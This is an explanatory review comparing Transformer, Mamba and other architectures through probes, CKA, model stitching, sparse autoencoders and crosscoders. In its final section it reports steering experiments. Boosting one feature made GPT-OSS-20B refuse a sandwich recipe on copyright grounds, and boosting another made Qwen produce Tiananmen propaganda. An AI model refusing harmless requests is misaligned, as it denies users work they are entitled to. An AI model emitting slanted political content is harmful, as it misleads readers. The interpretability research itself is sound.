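None of the networks came close to a perfect score of 1 on both measures. Mamba scored 0.68 for treating the same board alike and 0.73 for distinguishing different boards, while the Transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. On the first measure, the trained Transformer did no better than an untrained one, whereas an untrained Mamba scored only 0.30.

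Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks may therefore recover only as much of the board as they need to predict legal moves.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the accurate linear probes. A probe that is right on 98.6% of squares would get all 64 right only about 41% of the time if its errors were independent. Also, unlike probing, fine-tuning tests whether the network uses the board when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues didn't probe layer by layer, so their experiment doesn't show whether Mamba and the Transformer compute the board at similar depths.

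### Layer by layer in language models

In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) ran the same linear probes at every layer of 21 Transformers, state space models and hybrids. In one task, the prompt contained 35 key–value pairs and a request for the value of one key. In the other, it contained 13 documents, one of which held the answer to a question. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict where the relevant pair or document was. Guessing would be correct 9.1% of the time for the pairs and 14.3% for the documents.

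Four of the models had similar sizes and the same training text, and split text into tokens in the same way:

| Model | Pairs: best layer | Pairs: last layer | Documents: best layer | Documents: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (Transformer) | 99.8% (15 of 32) | 85.9% | 63.9% (11 of 32) | 45.1% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 70.7% (41 of 64) | 47.1% | 46.5% (36 of 64) | 32.8% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 79.8% (26 of 64) | 55.1% | 44.6% (10 of 64) | 30.0% |
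| Mamba2Attn-2.7B (hybrid) | 99.9% (37 of 64) | 90.8% | 58.8% (38 of 64) | 39.4% |

The models differed more in how accurately probes could read the answer's location than in which layer gave the best accuracy. In both tasks, accuracy peaked before the last layer in every model, and in 35 of 42 cases it peaked between one-third and two-thirds of the way through the network. The later decline may be harmless, since the model has to output the answer rather than its location.

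Probes on state space models did worst when the relevant pair was in the middle of the list, averaging 40.7%, compared with 88.2% for Transformers and 98.2% for hybrids. All three groups averaged over 90% when the pair was at the end. The hybrids' scores fit the ablation results, in which hybrid models needed attention for retrieval.

Architecture doesn't fully explain the results, though. GPT-Neo-2.7B, another Transformer trained on the same text, peaked at 82.1% on the pairs, closer to Mamba-2 than to Pythia. The document results are more consistent, as every Transformer scored higher than every state space model. Hoang and colleagues note that their models also differ in training history, and suggest training matched models to separate its effects from those of architecture.

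The layer at which probe accuracy peaks is even harder to attribute to architecture. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) describes probes for linguistic traits in two Transformers of about the same size. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose through the early and middle layers and then levelled off, whereas in Gemma-3-1B it was highest at the input and fell to chance by the last layer. If researchers had compared only one of these models with a Mamba model, they could easily have mistaken a difference between individual models for one between architectures.

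The task can also reverse the pattern. In *Refit the Probe*, a single-author preprint, Jiang (2026) trained small Transformers, Mambas and recurrent networks on the same tasks. When the task was to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, the Transformer's activations became more readable from layer to layer, while those of Mamba and the recurrent networks stayed hard to read until the last layer. When the task was to track how deeply brackets were nested, probes read the Transformer perfectly from the first layer, and the information built up gradually in the other networks.

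### Information present and information used

A probe can be equally accurate on two networks even when the activations it reads play different roles in them. A linear probe could read the difference x₁ − x₂ perfectly from either of the two adding networks, but the second network's output doesn't depend on the unit that holds this difference, while the first network's output depends on both of its units.

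Language models also seem to hold information that they don't always use. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Transformers can encode where the relevant information is and still fail to use it in their answers. Hoang and colleagues' own probes of state space models and hybrids don't settle whether those models use the information they encode.

One way to test whether a network uses the information it holds is to edit that information and see whether the output changes to match. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts how researchers altered Othello-GPT's activations so that a probe would read a different board, and the predicted moves changed to suit that board. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda counts these edits and the probes themselves as the original study's two main pieces of evidence. Simple edits along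 the directions found by linear probes later worked too. Such edits are much better evidence of use than probe accuracy alone, but these results come from Transformers. Hazineh and Zhang also found that their networks used the board information only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

Another way is to remove the information. Researchers commonly delete the one direction w that the probe relies on. If w has length 1, the new activations are

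h′ = h − (h · w)w

Some researchers delete what a probe reads from a network, then treat a large drop in performance as proof that the network needed the information, and no drop as proof that it didn't. Jiang found that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion leaves the information in place. If a network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy.

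New probes that Jiang trained after such deletions recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by almost a third, even though a new probe could still recover the nesting depth as well as before. The networks evidently depended on that particular direction rather than on having the information in any form.

Jiang then used an existing method that repeatedly finds and deletes directions until no linear probe can beat chance. This lowered the relative accuracy of the two pretrained models by 71% (Mamba) and 89% (Pythia), while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 3%. For Mamba on the odd-or-even task, deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but deleting all the directions the method found eliminated nearly all of it. From the single-direction test alone,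 a researcher might have concluded that Mamba holds this information without using it.

Jiang also found that, in every pretrained model studied, probes did best several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage. The peak layers in Hoang and colleagues' comparison may therefore not be the ones where the models use the location. Removing the location information at each layer would test this.

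Even the full removal deletes only what linear probes can read, so a network could still recover information encoded in other ways, like the colours in Othello-GPT. Deleting many directions may also remove other information that shares them, and deleting random directions may not fully control for that.

Researchers comparing architectures also need to read and edit the same quantity in each. Mamba's standard code returns a layer's output separately from the running total in the residual stream. Someone who records only the running total gets the activations from one layer too early, and Jiang found that these can differ greatly from the correct ones, especially in the first and last layers.

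Networks can also hold information outside the residual stream. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes reading both the residual stream and the recurrent memory in several Mamba models. In a hybrid that also has attention layers, this method misses the keys and values those layers store, so failing to find a fact in the residual stream or the recurrent memory doesn't show that the hybrid has lost it.

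## Representational similarity between differently built networks

A probe detects only the information a researcher chose to look for. Similarity scores don't require that choice, because they compare all of a layer's activations at once.

The order of units in a network is arbitrary, and networks of different designs may have different numbers of units, so most measures compare how similarly each network responds to different inputs. For example, two networks score as more similar if both respond to a cat much as they do to a dog, but very differently to a lorry.

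### Centred kernel alignment

One of the most widely used measures is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. A table X holds one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and a table Y holds the other network's activations on the same inputs. Researchers centre both tables by subtracting each column's mean, and then calculate

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the linear version of CKA.

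Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly a unit in one network varies together with a unit in the other. The formula includes every such pair, so no unit needs a counterpart in the other network. Equivalently, CKA compares XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which record how similarly each network responds to every pair of inputs. With n inputs, both are n × n tables, however many units the networks have. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1.

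Rotating one network's activations, reflecting them, or multiplying them all by the same number does not change the CKA score. The two adding networks therefore score exactly 1, although ablating their units has quite different effects. Stretching some directions more than others changes the CKA score, but not the score from an older measure called SVCCA.

### A missing signal

CKA gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, and these may not be the ones that matter for the output. Suppose a layer in network X has two units and a layer in network Y has one:

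| Input | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 5 | ½ | 5 |
| White cat | 5 | −½ | 5 |
| Black lorry | −5 | ½ | −5 |
| White lorry | −5 | −½ | −5 |

The columns are already centred. X's columns are orthogonal, with squared lengths of 100 and 1, and Y has only the longer one. The score is

CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995

The layers look almost identical, but Y has lost all information about colour. If the task is to name the colour, the rest of network X can use unit 2 to do so, but network Y can do no better than chance.

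The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Multiplying unit 2's activations by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves network X's function unchanged but lowers its CKA with Y to about 0.71. By contrast, the difference that determines the output in this example barely affects CKA.

Other measures miss different things. Linear regression from Y's activations predicts X's unit 1 perfectly and its unit 2 not at all, so a unit-by-unit score would reveal the missing signal. Mutual nearest neighbours, another popular measure, finds the k inputs closest to each input in each network and calculates the share that the two networks have in common. With k = 1, this score is a perfect 1, because in both networks each cat's nearest neighbour is the other cat and each lorry's is the other lorry.

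A few directions can also dominate real activations. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared networks that process photographs with language models that read the captions. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. If a component contributes mainly to the many weaker directions, a high CKA score is poor evidence that another network has a similar component.

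### Matching layers

In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to match layers between networks. Researchers score every pair of layers, one from each network, and arrange the scores in a grid called a layer map. A sensible first test is a seed control, which compares two networks that differ only in their random seed, because layer 5 of one should presumably match layer 5 of the other. Kornblith and colleagues found strong correspondences of this kind, which made CKA attractive for comparing different architectures as well.

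Maithra Raghu and colleagues compared vision Transformers with convolutional networks in 2021. According to *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*, the two kinds of network develop notably different features in their early layers but more similar ones in their later layers. This may be because attention can combine distant patches from the first layer on, while a convolutional network needs many layers to combine information from across the image.

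A layer map can suggest the depth at which similar information about the image becomes available in each network, but not which part of a layer is responsible. A vision Transformer's layer contains several attention heads and an MLP, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives one score for their combined output. If researchers record the residual stream, the activations also include everything that earlier layers added, so two networks may look similar at layer 10 because of what layer 3 added. Even a perfect match between a block of convolutions and a block of attention layers wouldn't show that any particular convolution corresponds to any particular head.

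Similarity scores sometimes reflect architecture. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* found that recurrent networks clustered by architecture when compared with either CKA or SVCCA. It is harder to determine whether such scores can identify the architecture of a single large network.

### Identifying a known network

Neuroscientists often judge a model of the brain by how well its activations match recordings from an animal. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, compared many image networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. Networks with very different designs scored almost the same, with a standard deviation below 0.03 in three of the four brain areas. Either the designs were about equally good models of those areas, or the method couldn't distinguish between them.

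The researchers replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. The six architectures they used were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet-18), a recurrent network called CORnet-S, a vision Transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which uses MLPs instead of attention to combine information from different patches. In each test, one served as the target and all six were candidates. The candidate with the target's architecture started from different random weights than the target, except in one MLP-Mixer test, where the two networks had identical weights. This was much easier than identifying a brain's architecture, because the right answer was always among the candidates and the activations contained no noise.

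One method used linear regression to predict the response of each of 3,000 units in a target layer from a candidate network's activations. The candidate's score was the median correlation between the predicted and actual responses. The correct architecture scored highest for most target layers, but another architecture scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S was the best match for some layers of ResNet-18, so a researcher who didn't know the target's architecture would have inferred that ResNet-18 has recurrent connections, which it lacks. For a number of other layers, the correct architecture scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin.

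CKA did better. The right architecture scored highest for every target tested, although some wrong ones came close. The margin was larger when the researchers used all of a target's units instead of a sample of 3,000.

The choice of images also affected the results. Han and colleagues measured how clearly the right architecture stood out with

(s − m) / (s + m)

where s is the right architecture's score and m is the average score of the others. If s is 0.9 and m is 0.6, for instance, the index is 0.2. It was higher for photographs and images of synthetic objects than for textures and noise, and it rose with the depth of the target layer. Two researchers who compare the same networks on different images could therefore disagree about how distinct the architectures are.

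The researchers then tested whether a score could identify a type of component. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision Transformers with three targets, leaving out any candidate with the same design as the target. This table shows the number of target layers for which the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

| Target | CKA | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 | 3 |
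| ResNet-34 (convolutional) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (vision Transformer) | 7 | 1 |

Even where the groups' averages differed, individual scores overlapped at almost every layer. A researcher who tried only one or two candidates of each type could easily have picked the wrong type.

CKA and regression may not be at fault, since convolution and attention may really produce similar activations after training on the same photographs. In that case, little can be learned from the activations about which component produced them, let alone how. Han and colleagues suggest designing inputs on which the architectures should behave differently. For example, a test could check whether distant parts of an image affect each other's processing, which would help distinguish a densely connected network from one with only local connections. Unlike an overall similarity score, such a test starts with a prediction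 about a particular component.

In 2021 Ding and colleagues examined how CKA and related measures react to changes that don't affect a network's behaviour, like the rescaling of unit 2 in the example above. A later benchmark, ReSi, judges similarity measures in two ways. One compares similarity scores with differences in the networks' predictions. The other uses experiments designed so that the correct order of the scores is known, and counts how often a measure gets the order right. Both can help researchers choose a measure, but neither shows what a component does.

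### Stitching networks together

Researchers calculate CKA from activations alone, so the score doesn't show whether one network could use what another has computed. Model stitching tests this directly. Researchers connect the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver, through a new linear layer called the stitch, and train only this layer. If the combined network performs as well as the receiver did on its own, they call the two networks compatible at that depth.

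Lenc and Vedaldi proposed the method in 2015. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that Lenc and Vedaldi could join networks trained on different photograph collections, one of objects and one of places, without much loss of performance, and that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. *Model Stitching* extended the method to layers of different shapes, which makes it possible to join different architectures.

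Stitching and similarity scores are related in theory. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that a measure from the same family as CKA can bound the error after stitching. But successful stitching doesn't imply that the two networks hold the same information.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) demonstrated this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained a receiver to recognise grey handwritten digits and a sender to recognise plain patches of ten colours. Using only the coloured patches, they then trained a stitch to map each colour to one of the receiver's ten digits. The combined network was right 100% of the time, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own task. By the usual standard, the two networks were fully compatible, even though the sender had been trained to recognise only colour and the receiver only shape.

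Stitching could work even when the sender wasn't a network. The researchers made ten clusters by adding noise to ten random vectors, and successfully stitched these into the digit network. They repeated this with a network that recognises a thousand kinds of object in ImageNet photographs. Stitching failed at the two earliest points, with accuracy below 5%, but accuracy reached 97% at the next point and 100% at the three after that. The receiver's own accuracy on photographs was 76%. They also joined an image network to the final layer of a network that recognises birdsong, which gave 88% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's original 78%.

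Smith and colleagues think stitching works in these cases because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters. Geometry supports this, since a linear map plus a constant can move ten points to any ten others if the original ten span at least nine dimensions. The stitch therefore only needs to send each cluster to a place that the receiver already maps to some answer, whatever the clusters mean. Accuracy fell when the researchers added more noise, which made the clusters harder to separate.

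In several of these experiments, the researchers departed from ordinary stitching by training the stitch on a different task from the receiver's. They also ran the usual version, in which sender and receiver can both solve the same task. In that version, on images where each digit always had its own colour, a network that relied on colour was compatible with one that relied on shape. All these tests used senders and receivers of identical architecture, so they show that stitching can mislead even in the simplest case. Failure to stitch two networks is also hard to interpret, because a suitable stitch may exist that training didn't find.

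Part of the problem may be that researchers usually train the stitch only to get the final answers right. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that a stitch trained this way can feed the receiver activations very unlike any it normally gets, even when the two layers have identical architecture. A layer can even seem more similar to some other layers than to itself under this measure. The paper recommends training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations instead, which makes it harder for the stitch to exploit quirks in the later layers.

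*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) replies to Smith and colleagues that standard stitching doesn't account for a network's invariances, the input changes it ignores. For example, a network that relies on shape ignores a change of colour that would affect one relying on colour. The paper also warns that matching activations at the stitch can be too strict, since some differences in them may not matter to the later layers. One of its methods trains the stitch so that the receiver's later layers, up to the one before the output, behave as they do in the intact receiver. Such methods may detect when two networks use different cues, but they still compare whole layers.

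Transplanting a single component, as Bick and colleagues did when they moved an attention head from Llama to Llamba, can be more informative because there is no stitch that could learn to perform the component's computation. But it requires networks whose layers already match. For other networks, stitching from an untrained network is a useful control, because it shows how much the stitch and the receiver can achieve without anything the sender has learned.

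### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues argue that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even when their architectures, training objectives and kinds of data differ. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models, using mutual nearest neighbours to measure similarity. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar activations than models that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar its activations for the captions tended to be to a vision model's activations for the pictures. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers say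 they don't know whether to regard the remaining gap as noise or as major differences.

Part of the apparent trend may come from the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA is higher by chance in wider networks. For two sets of independent random activations, with d units each and n inputs, a rough calculation gives a CKA of

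d / (n + d)

With 1,024 units and 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.5. The corresponding figure for mutual nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10, and it doesn't depend on width. Depth also tends to raise scores, because researchers often report only the highest score among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that a picture is compared with another picture's caption. They recalculate the best score after each of many shuffles and find a threshold t that chance rarely exceeds. A raw score s then becomes

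(s − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if s is below t. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Any comparison of architectures with different widths or depths needs some correction of this kind.

After the correction, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close to one another, but not on how far apart inputs are. They see this as refining Huh and colleagues' hypothesis rather than refuting it.

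Koepke and colleagues doubt that even this agreement is very detailed. A picture's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures may not be very similar to it, because the collection contains nothing closer. When the researchers searched among 15 million pictures and captions, the agreement between a vision model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only if they enlarged the neighbourhoods in proportion to the collection. In the larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

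Agreement between two vision models or two language models held up much better, at 0.35 to 0.62, so the drop wasn't just a result of using more data. This result is more relevant to comparisons of architecture, although many of the models were Transformers and so already shared much of their design.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions Gröger and colleagues' conclusion in another way. Mutual nearest neighbours uses only which inputs are close, while CKA also depends on how similar they are, so the two differ in more than whether they measure local or global structure. The paper adds a global measure that links all the inputs into one connected tree for each network, with the smallest possible total distance. It then calculates the share of links that appear in both trees, regardless of their lengths.

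Agreement on these links generally rose with the models' capacity, as agreement on neighbours did. It weakened at both scales when the researchers also required the distances to match. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|ln a − ln b| / τ)

where a and b are the link's lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale, and a smaller τ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 with τ = 1 but only about 0.00007 with τ = 0.01. The strict settings therefore require almost exact agreement, and it's not surprising that differently trained networks fail to meet them. The results suggest that networks share some broad relations between inputs as well as local ones. They don't answer Koepke and colleagues' objection that agreement on close neighbours collapses in much larger collections.

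Even complete convergence would reveal little about individual components. If convolutional networks and Transformers came to represent the same relations between inputs, we would learn that convolution and attention can both contribute to that result, but not what either does. The shared relations might come from the training data or the task. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may push models towards similar solutions, which would weaken any inference drawn from agreement between models.

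The hypothesis also applies only to networks that are good at many tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one narrow purpose may find a shortcut that other systems don't share. Most of the experiments that come close to identifying a component's function, such as those on associative recall and modular addition, use narrow tasks. A researcher can't assume that the mechanisms found in those small networks will converge as models grow, or infer which mechanism large models use from the fact that they converge.

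In 2023, Dravid and colleagues found units that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models with different architectures and training. They called these units Rosetta Neurons. Because the units respond to similar things, they may play the same role in each model, but researchers would have to intervene on them to find out whether the rest of each network uses them in the same way.

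## Matching features and circuits across language models

The universality hypothesis, which Chris Olah and colleagues introduced in 2020, holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and connect them into the same circuits. If it is true, there should be many more matches like the Rosetta Neurons, and a researcher who works out a circuit in one language model can expect to find it in others. A feature that appears in Transformers but never in state space models would then be a clue to what attention contributes.

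The hypothesis could hold across random seeds, sizes, architectures, or languages and kinds of data, and evidence for one version isn't evidence for the others. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, tested it across architectures by comparing a Transformer, Pythia-160M, with Mamba-130M. The two models are about the same size, were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer.

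### From units to features

Single units match poorly between Pythia and Mamba. Mamba has no MLP layers, so its closest equivalent to an MLP unit in Pythia is an activation inside one of its blocks. Wang and colleagues correlated every MLP unit in Pythia with every such activation in Mamba and found almost no similarity. Units match poorly even within one architecture. An earlier study that they cite found that only 1% to 5% of units had a counterpart in a Transformer trained from another seed.

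Superposition is one likely reason, because different networks may spread the same features across their units differently. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this by rewriting a layer's activations x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and constant that detect it, and dᵢ is its direction in the layer. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while penalising the sum of the fᵢ, so that most features are off on any one token.

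The earlier example of two units holding three features shows why this helps. The second feature had the direction (−½, √3/2). An SAE that has learned all three directions turns that activation into (0, 1, 0), meaning that only the second feature is on. Suppose another network holds the same features with every direction rotated by 90°, so that the second feature's direction is (−√3/2, −½). Its units respond quite differently, but an SAE trained on that network can learn the rotated directions and give (0, 1, 0) again. The features can be matched this way even if the two networks have different numbers of units.

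This assumes that both SAEs find the same features. SAE training starts from random weights and uses random batches of data, so two SAEs can differ even when trained on the same network.

### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activation correlated most strongly with that of the Pythia feature. They repeated the search in a copy of Pythia trained from another seed and in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

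| Where they searched for a match | What differs from the original | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia, new SAEs | SAE training | 0.81 |
| Pythia from another seed | SAE training, model training | 0.76 |
| Mamba | SAE training, model training, architecture | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture apparently lowered the similarity score by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 was present even when the model was the same, so the method itself seems to be the largest source of mismatch. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

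The averages could hide features that depend heavily on architecture, so Wang and colleagues also subtracted each feature's best correlation in the other Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90% of them. They found similar results with RWKV, a recurrent language model, though the correlations were slightly lower.

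The gap of 0.02 depends on a single alternative seed, so it isn't clear how much the figure of 0.76 would vary from seed to seed. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, so it offered twice as many candidate features for each match, which may have raised its score. But that effect can't have been very large, because the correlations were higher when Wang and colleagues searched from Mamba to Pythia, with half as many candidates. They attribute the higher correlations to Mamba's larger share of simple features.

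### Simple features match best

Simpler features tend to score much higher. Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate features for complexity, from those that respond to one particular token to those that respond to a broad theme in varied contexts. Features with correlations near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no recognisable meaning and may have been noise from training.

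Two features can match well in meaning even if their activations are only moderately correlated. For example, both might respond to expressions of regret, one more strongly to "sorry" and the other to "unfortunately". The same pattern appeared between the two Pythia models, so complexity rather than architecture explains much of the variation in the scores. Subtracting the seed control removes most of the effect of complexity.

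Easy matches between features are not very informative, because any network that reads text has to register which token it is reading. An SAE might find a feature for an opening bracket even in an untrained network. Wang and colleagues' lower baseline used units from trained models. A baseline of SAE features from untrained models would show how many of the matches depend on training.

Matched features also tended to be at similar relative depths. For instance, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. The depths corresponded less closely near the input, where Mamba's first seven layers tended to match Pythia's first three. Mamba seems to use a larger share of its layers for simple features.

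These results don't fully show what each component does. A correlation compares what activates two features, not how the rest of each network uses them. And because the SAEs read the residual stream, a match doesn't show whether attention, an MLP or a state space model produced the feature. A researcher could find out by ablating components in each network to see which ones a matched feature depends on.

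### Two conflicting headlines

Two papers from 2026 suggest that Wang and colleagues' result either understates how well features match across architectures or greatly overstates it. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature, and they expect methods developed for Transformers to carry over to state space models. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, report that only 5% of features transfer between Mamba and a Transformer, and they conclude that features which look alike often encode different information.

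| | Wang and colleagues | Nagaraj and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer compared with Mamba-130M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small |
| Measure | Correlation of activation strengths | Overlap of the tokens on which features are active | Not defined alongside the result |
| Baseline | Another model seed, another SAE seed, single units | None | None given alongside the result |
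| Main result | Average of 0.74 | 99.98% above 0.35 | Activation similarity 0.78, functional similarity 0.23, 5% transferable |

Nagaraj and colleagues took one middle layer from each model and ran both on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a feature as active on a token if its activation was above zero, however slightly. For each Mamba feature, they then found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity:

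J = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

A J of 0.35 is not high. At that score, two features that are each active on 1,000 tokens share about 519 of them, so each is active without the other on almost half of its tokens. No pair in the study scored above 0.412.

Nagaraj and colleagues also based the threshold on their data. The best scores for all 12,288 Mamba features lay between 0.234 and 0.412, and the researchers set their category boundaries within that range. All but three features scored above 0.35. The researchers say that the thresholds only describe their data, and that comparing random pairs of features would give a firmer standard. Without such a baseline, the 99.98% figure reflects their choice of threshold.

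Chance could in principle produce scores this high. A Pythia feature that is active on every token would have a J of 0.4 with any Mamba feature that is active on 40% of tokens, whatever that feature responds to. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often their features are active, so chance remains a possible explanation. It would also explain why the scores fall in such a narrow band, which is surprising if the features range from single punctuation marks to broad topics.

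Low overlap doesn't prove that the features are badly matched either, because overlap and correlation can disagree. Here are two invented pairs of features and their activations on four tokens:

| Pair | Transformer feature | Mamba feature | Correlation | Overlap (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 4, 0, 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 2 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The features in the first pair are active on the same tokens but with different strengths, which affects the correlation but not the overlap. In the second pair, two faint activations reduce the overlap to a third but barely change the correlation. If many of the features in Nagaraj and colleagues' SAEs were faintly active on irrelevant tokens, good matches could still have low scores.

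The researchers also examined one of the three exceptions. The Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, hyphens and some capital letters, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to the line break after a time in a table. The researchers suggest that Mamba's fixed-size memory forces it to use one feature for unrelated kinds of formatting. But their Mamba SAE had 12,288 features and their Pythia SAE had 32,768, and a smaller SAE may have to combine patterns that a larger one can separate. They acknowledge this problem and present their explanation as a hypothesis.

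Mohan and colleagues' figures are even harder to assess. They appear in one appendix paragraph of a paper mainly about improving Mamba's performance, where the researchers don't explain how they measured functional similarity or what makes a feature transferable. The models they compare also differ in training data as well as architecture. They describe their Transformer as trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, whereas Mamba was trained on a much larger and more varied collection.

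The SAEs described in the paper are also unusual because they compress 768 activations into 230 features, whereas Wang and colleagues expanded 768 into 24,576. A dictionary smaller than the layer is poorly suited to separating features in superposition. If the 5% refers to features from these SAEs, it may reflect the dictionary's size more than the models.

The two results are compatible as measurements, because features can be active on many of the same tokens and still have different effects. Activation similarity would then be high and functional similarity low, as Mohan and colleagues report. The papers' broad conclusions conflict, but neither paper has the baselines to support its conclusion. Wang and colleagues' study is better evidence that Mamba and Transformers share many features, although it didn't test function.

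### Crosscoders

Two separate SAEs may divide the same information differently, which complicates matching their features. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a single dictionary for both models. It takes the two models' activations on the same text, computes one set of feature strengths, and uses them to reconstruct both sets of activations. Each feature therefore has one strength but two directions, dᴬ in model A and dᴮ in model B.

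The lengths of these directions indicate which model a feature belongs to:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A feature with R near ½ contributes about equally to both models' reconstructions, and one with R near 1 contributes almost only to model A's. If the lengths are 3 for model A and 1 for model B, R is 0.75.

Crosscoders tend to miss what is particular to one model, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the training error more than one that helps with only one. To counteract this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Each model's reconstruction can use only its own features and the shared ones, so a feature reserved for A cannot reduce the error in reconstructing B.

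The first test used artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which about 51 belonged only to model A and about 51 only to model B. The new design recovered more of these exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also generally produced more false positives, either by assigning shared concepts to one model or by reserving features that matched no concept.

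The researchers then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 131,072 features and reserving 5% of them for features exclusive to each model. One of Qwen's reserved features concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, but it produced propaganda about them when the researchers strengthened this feature and gave a more truthful answer when they reversed it. A feature reserved for Llama made it assert American superiority. In a second comparison, a feature in GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals on copyright grounds, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe.

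These experiments test what features do, which Wang and colleagues' correlations can't show. To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They used the map to transfer the feature to the other model, strengthened it in both, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. All the political features received the highest exclusivity score. Features from the reserved partitions also tended to score higher than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder.

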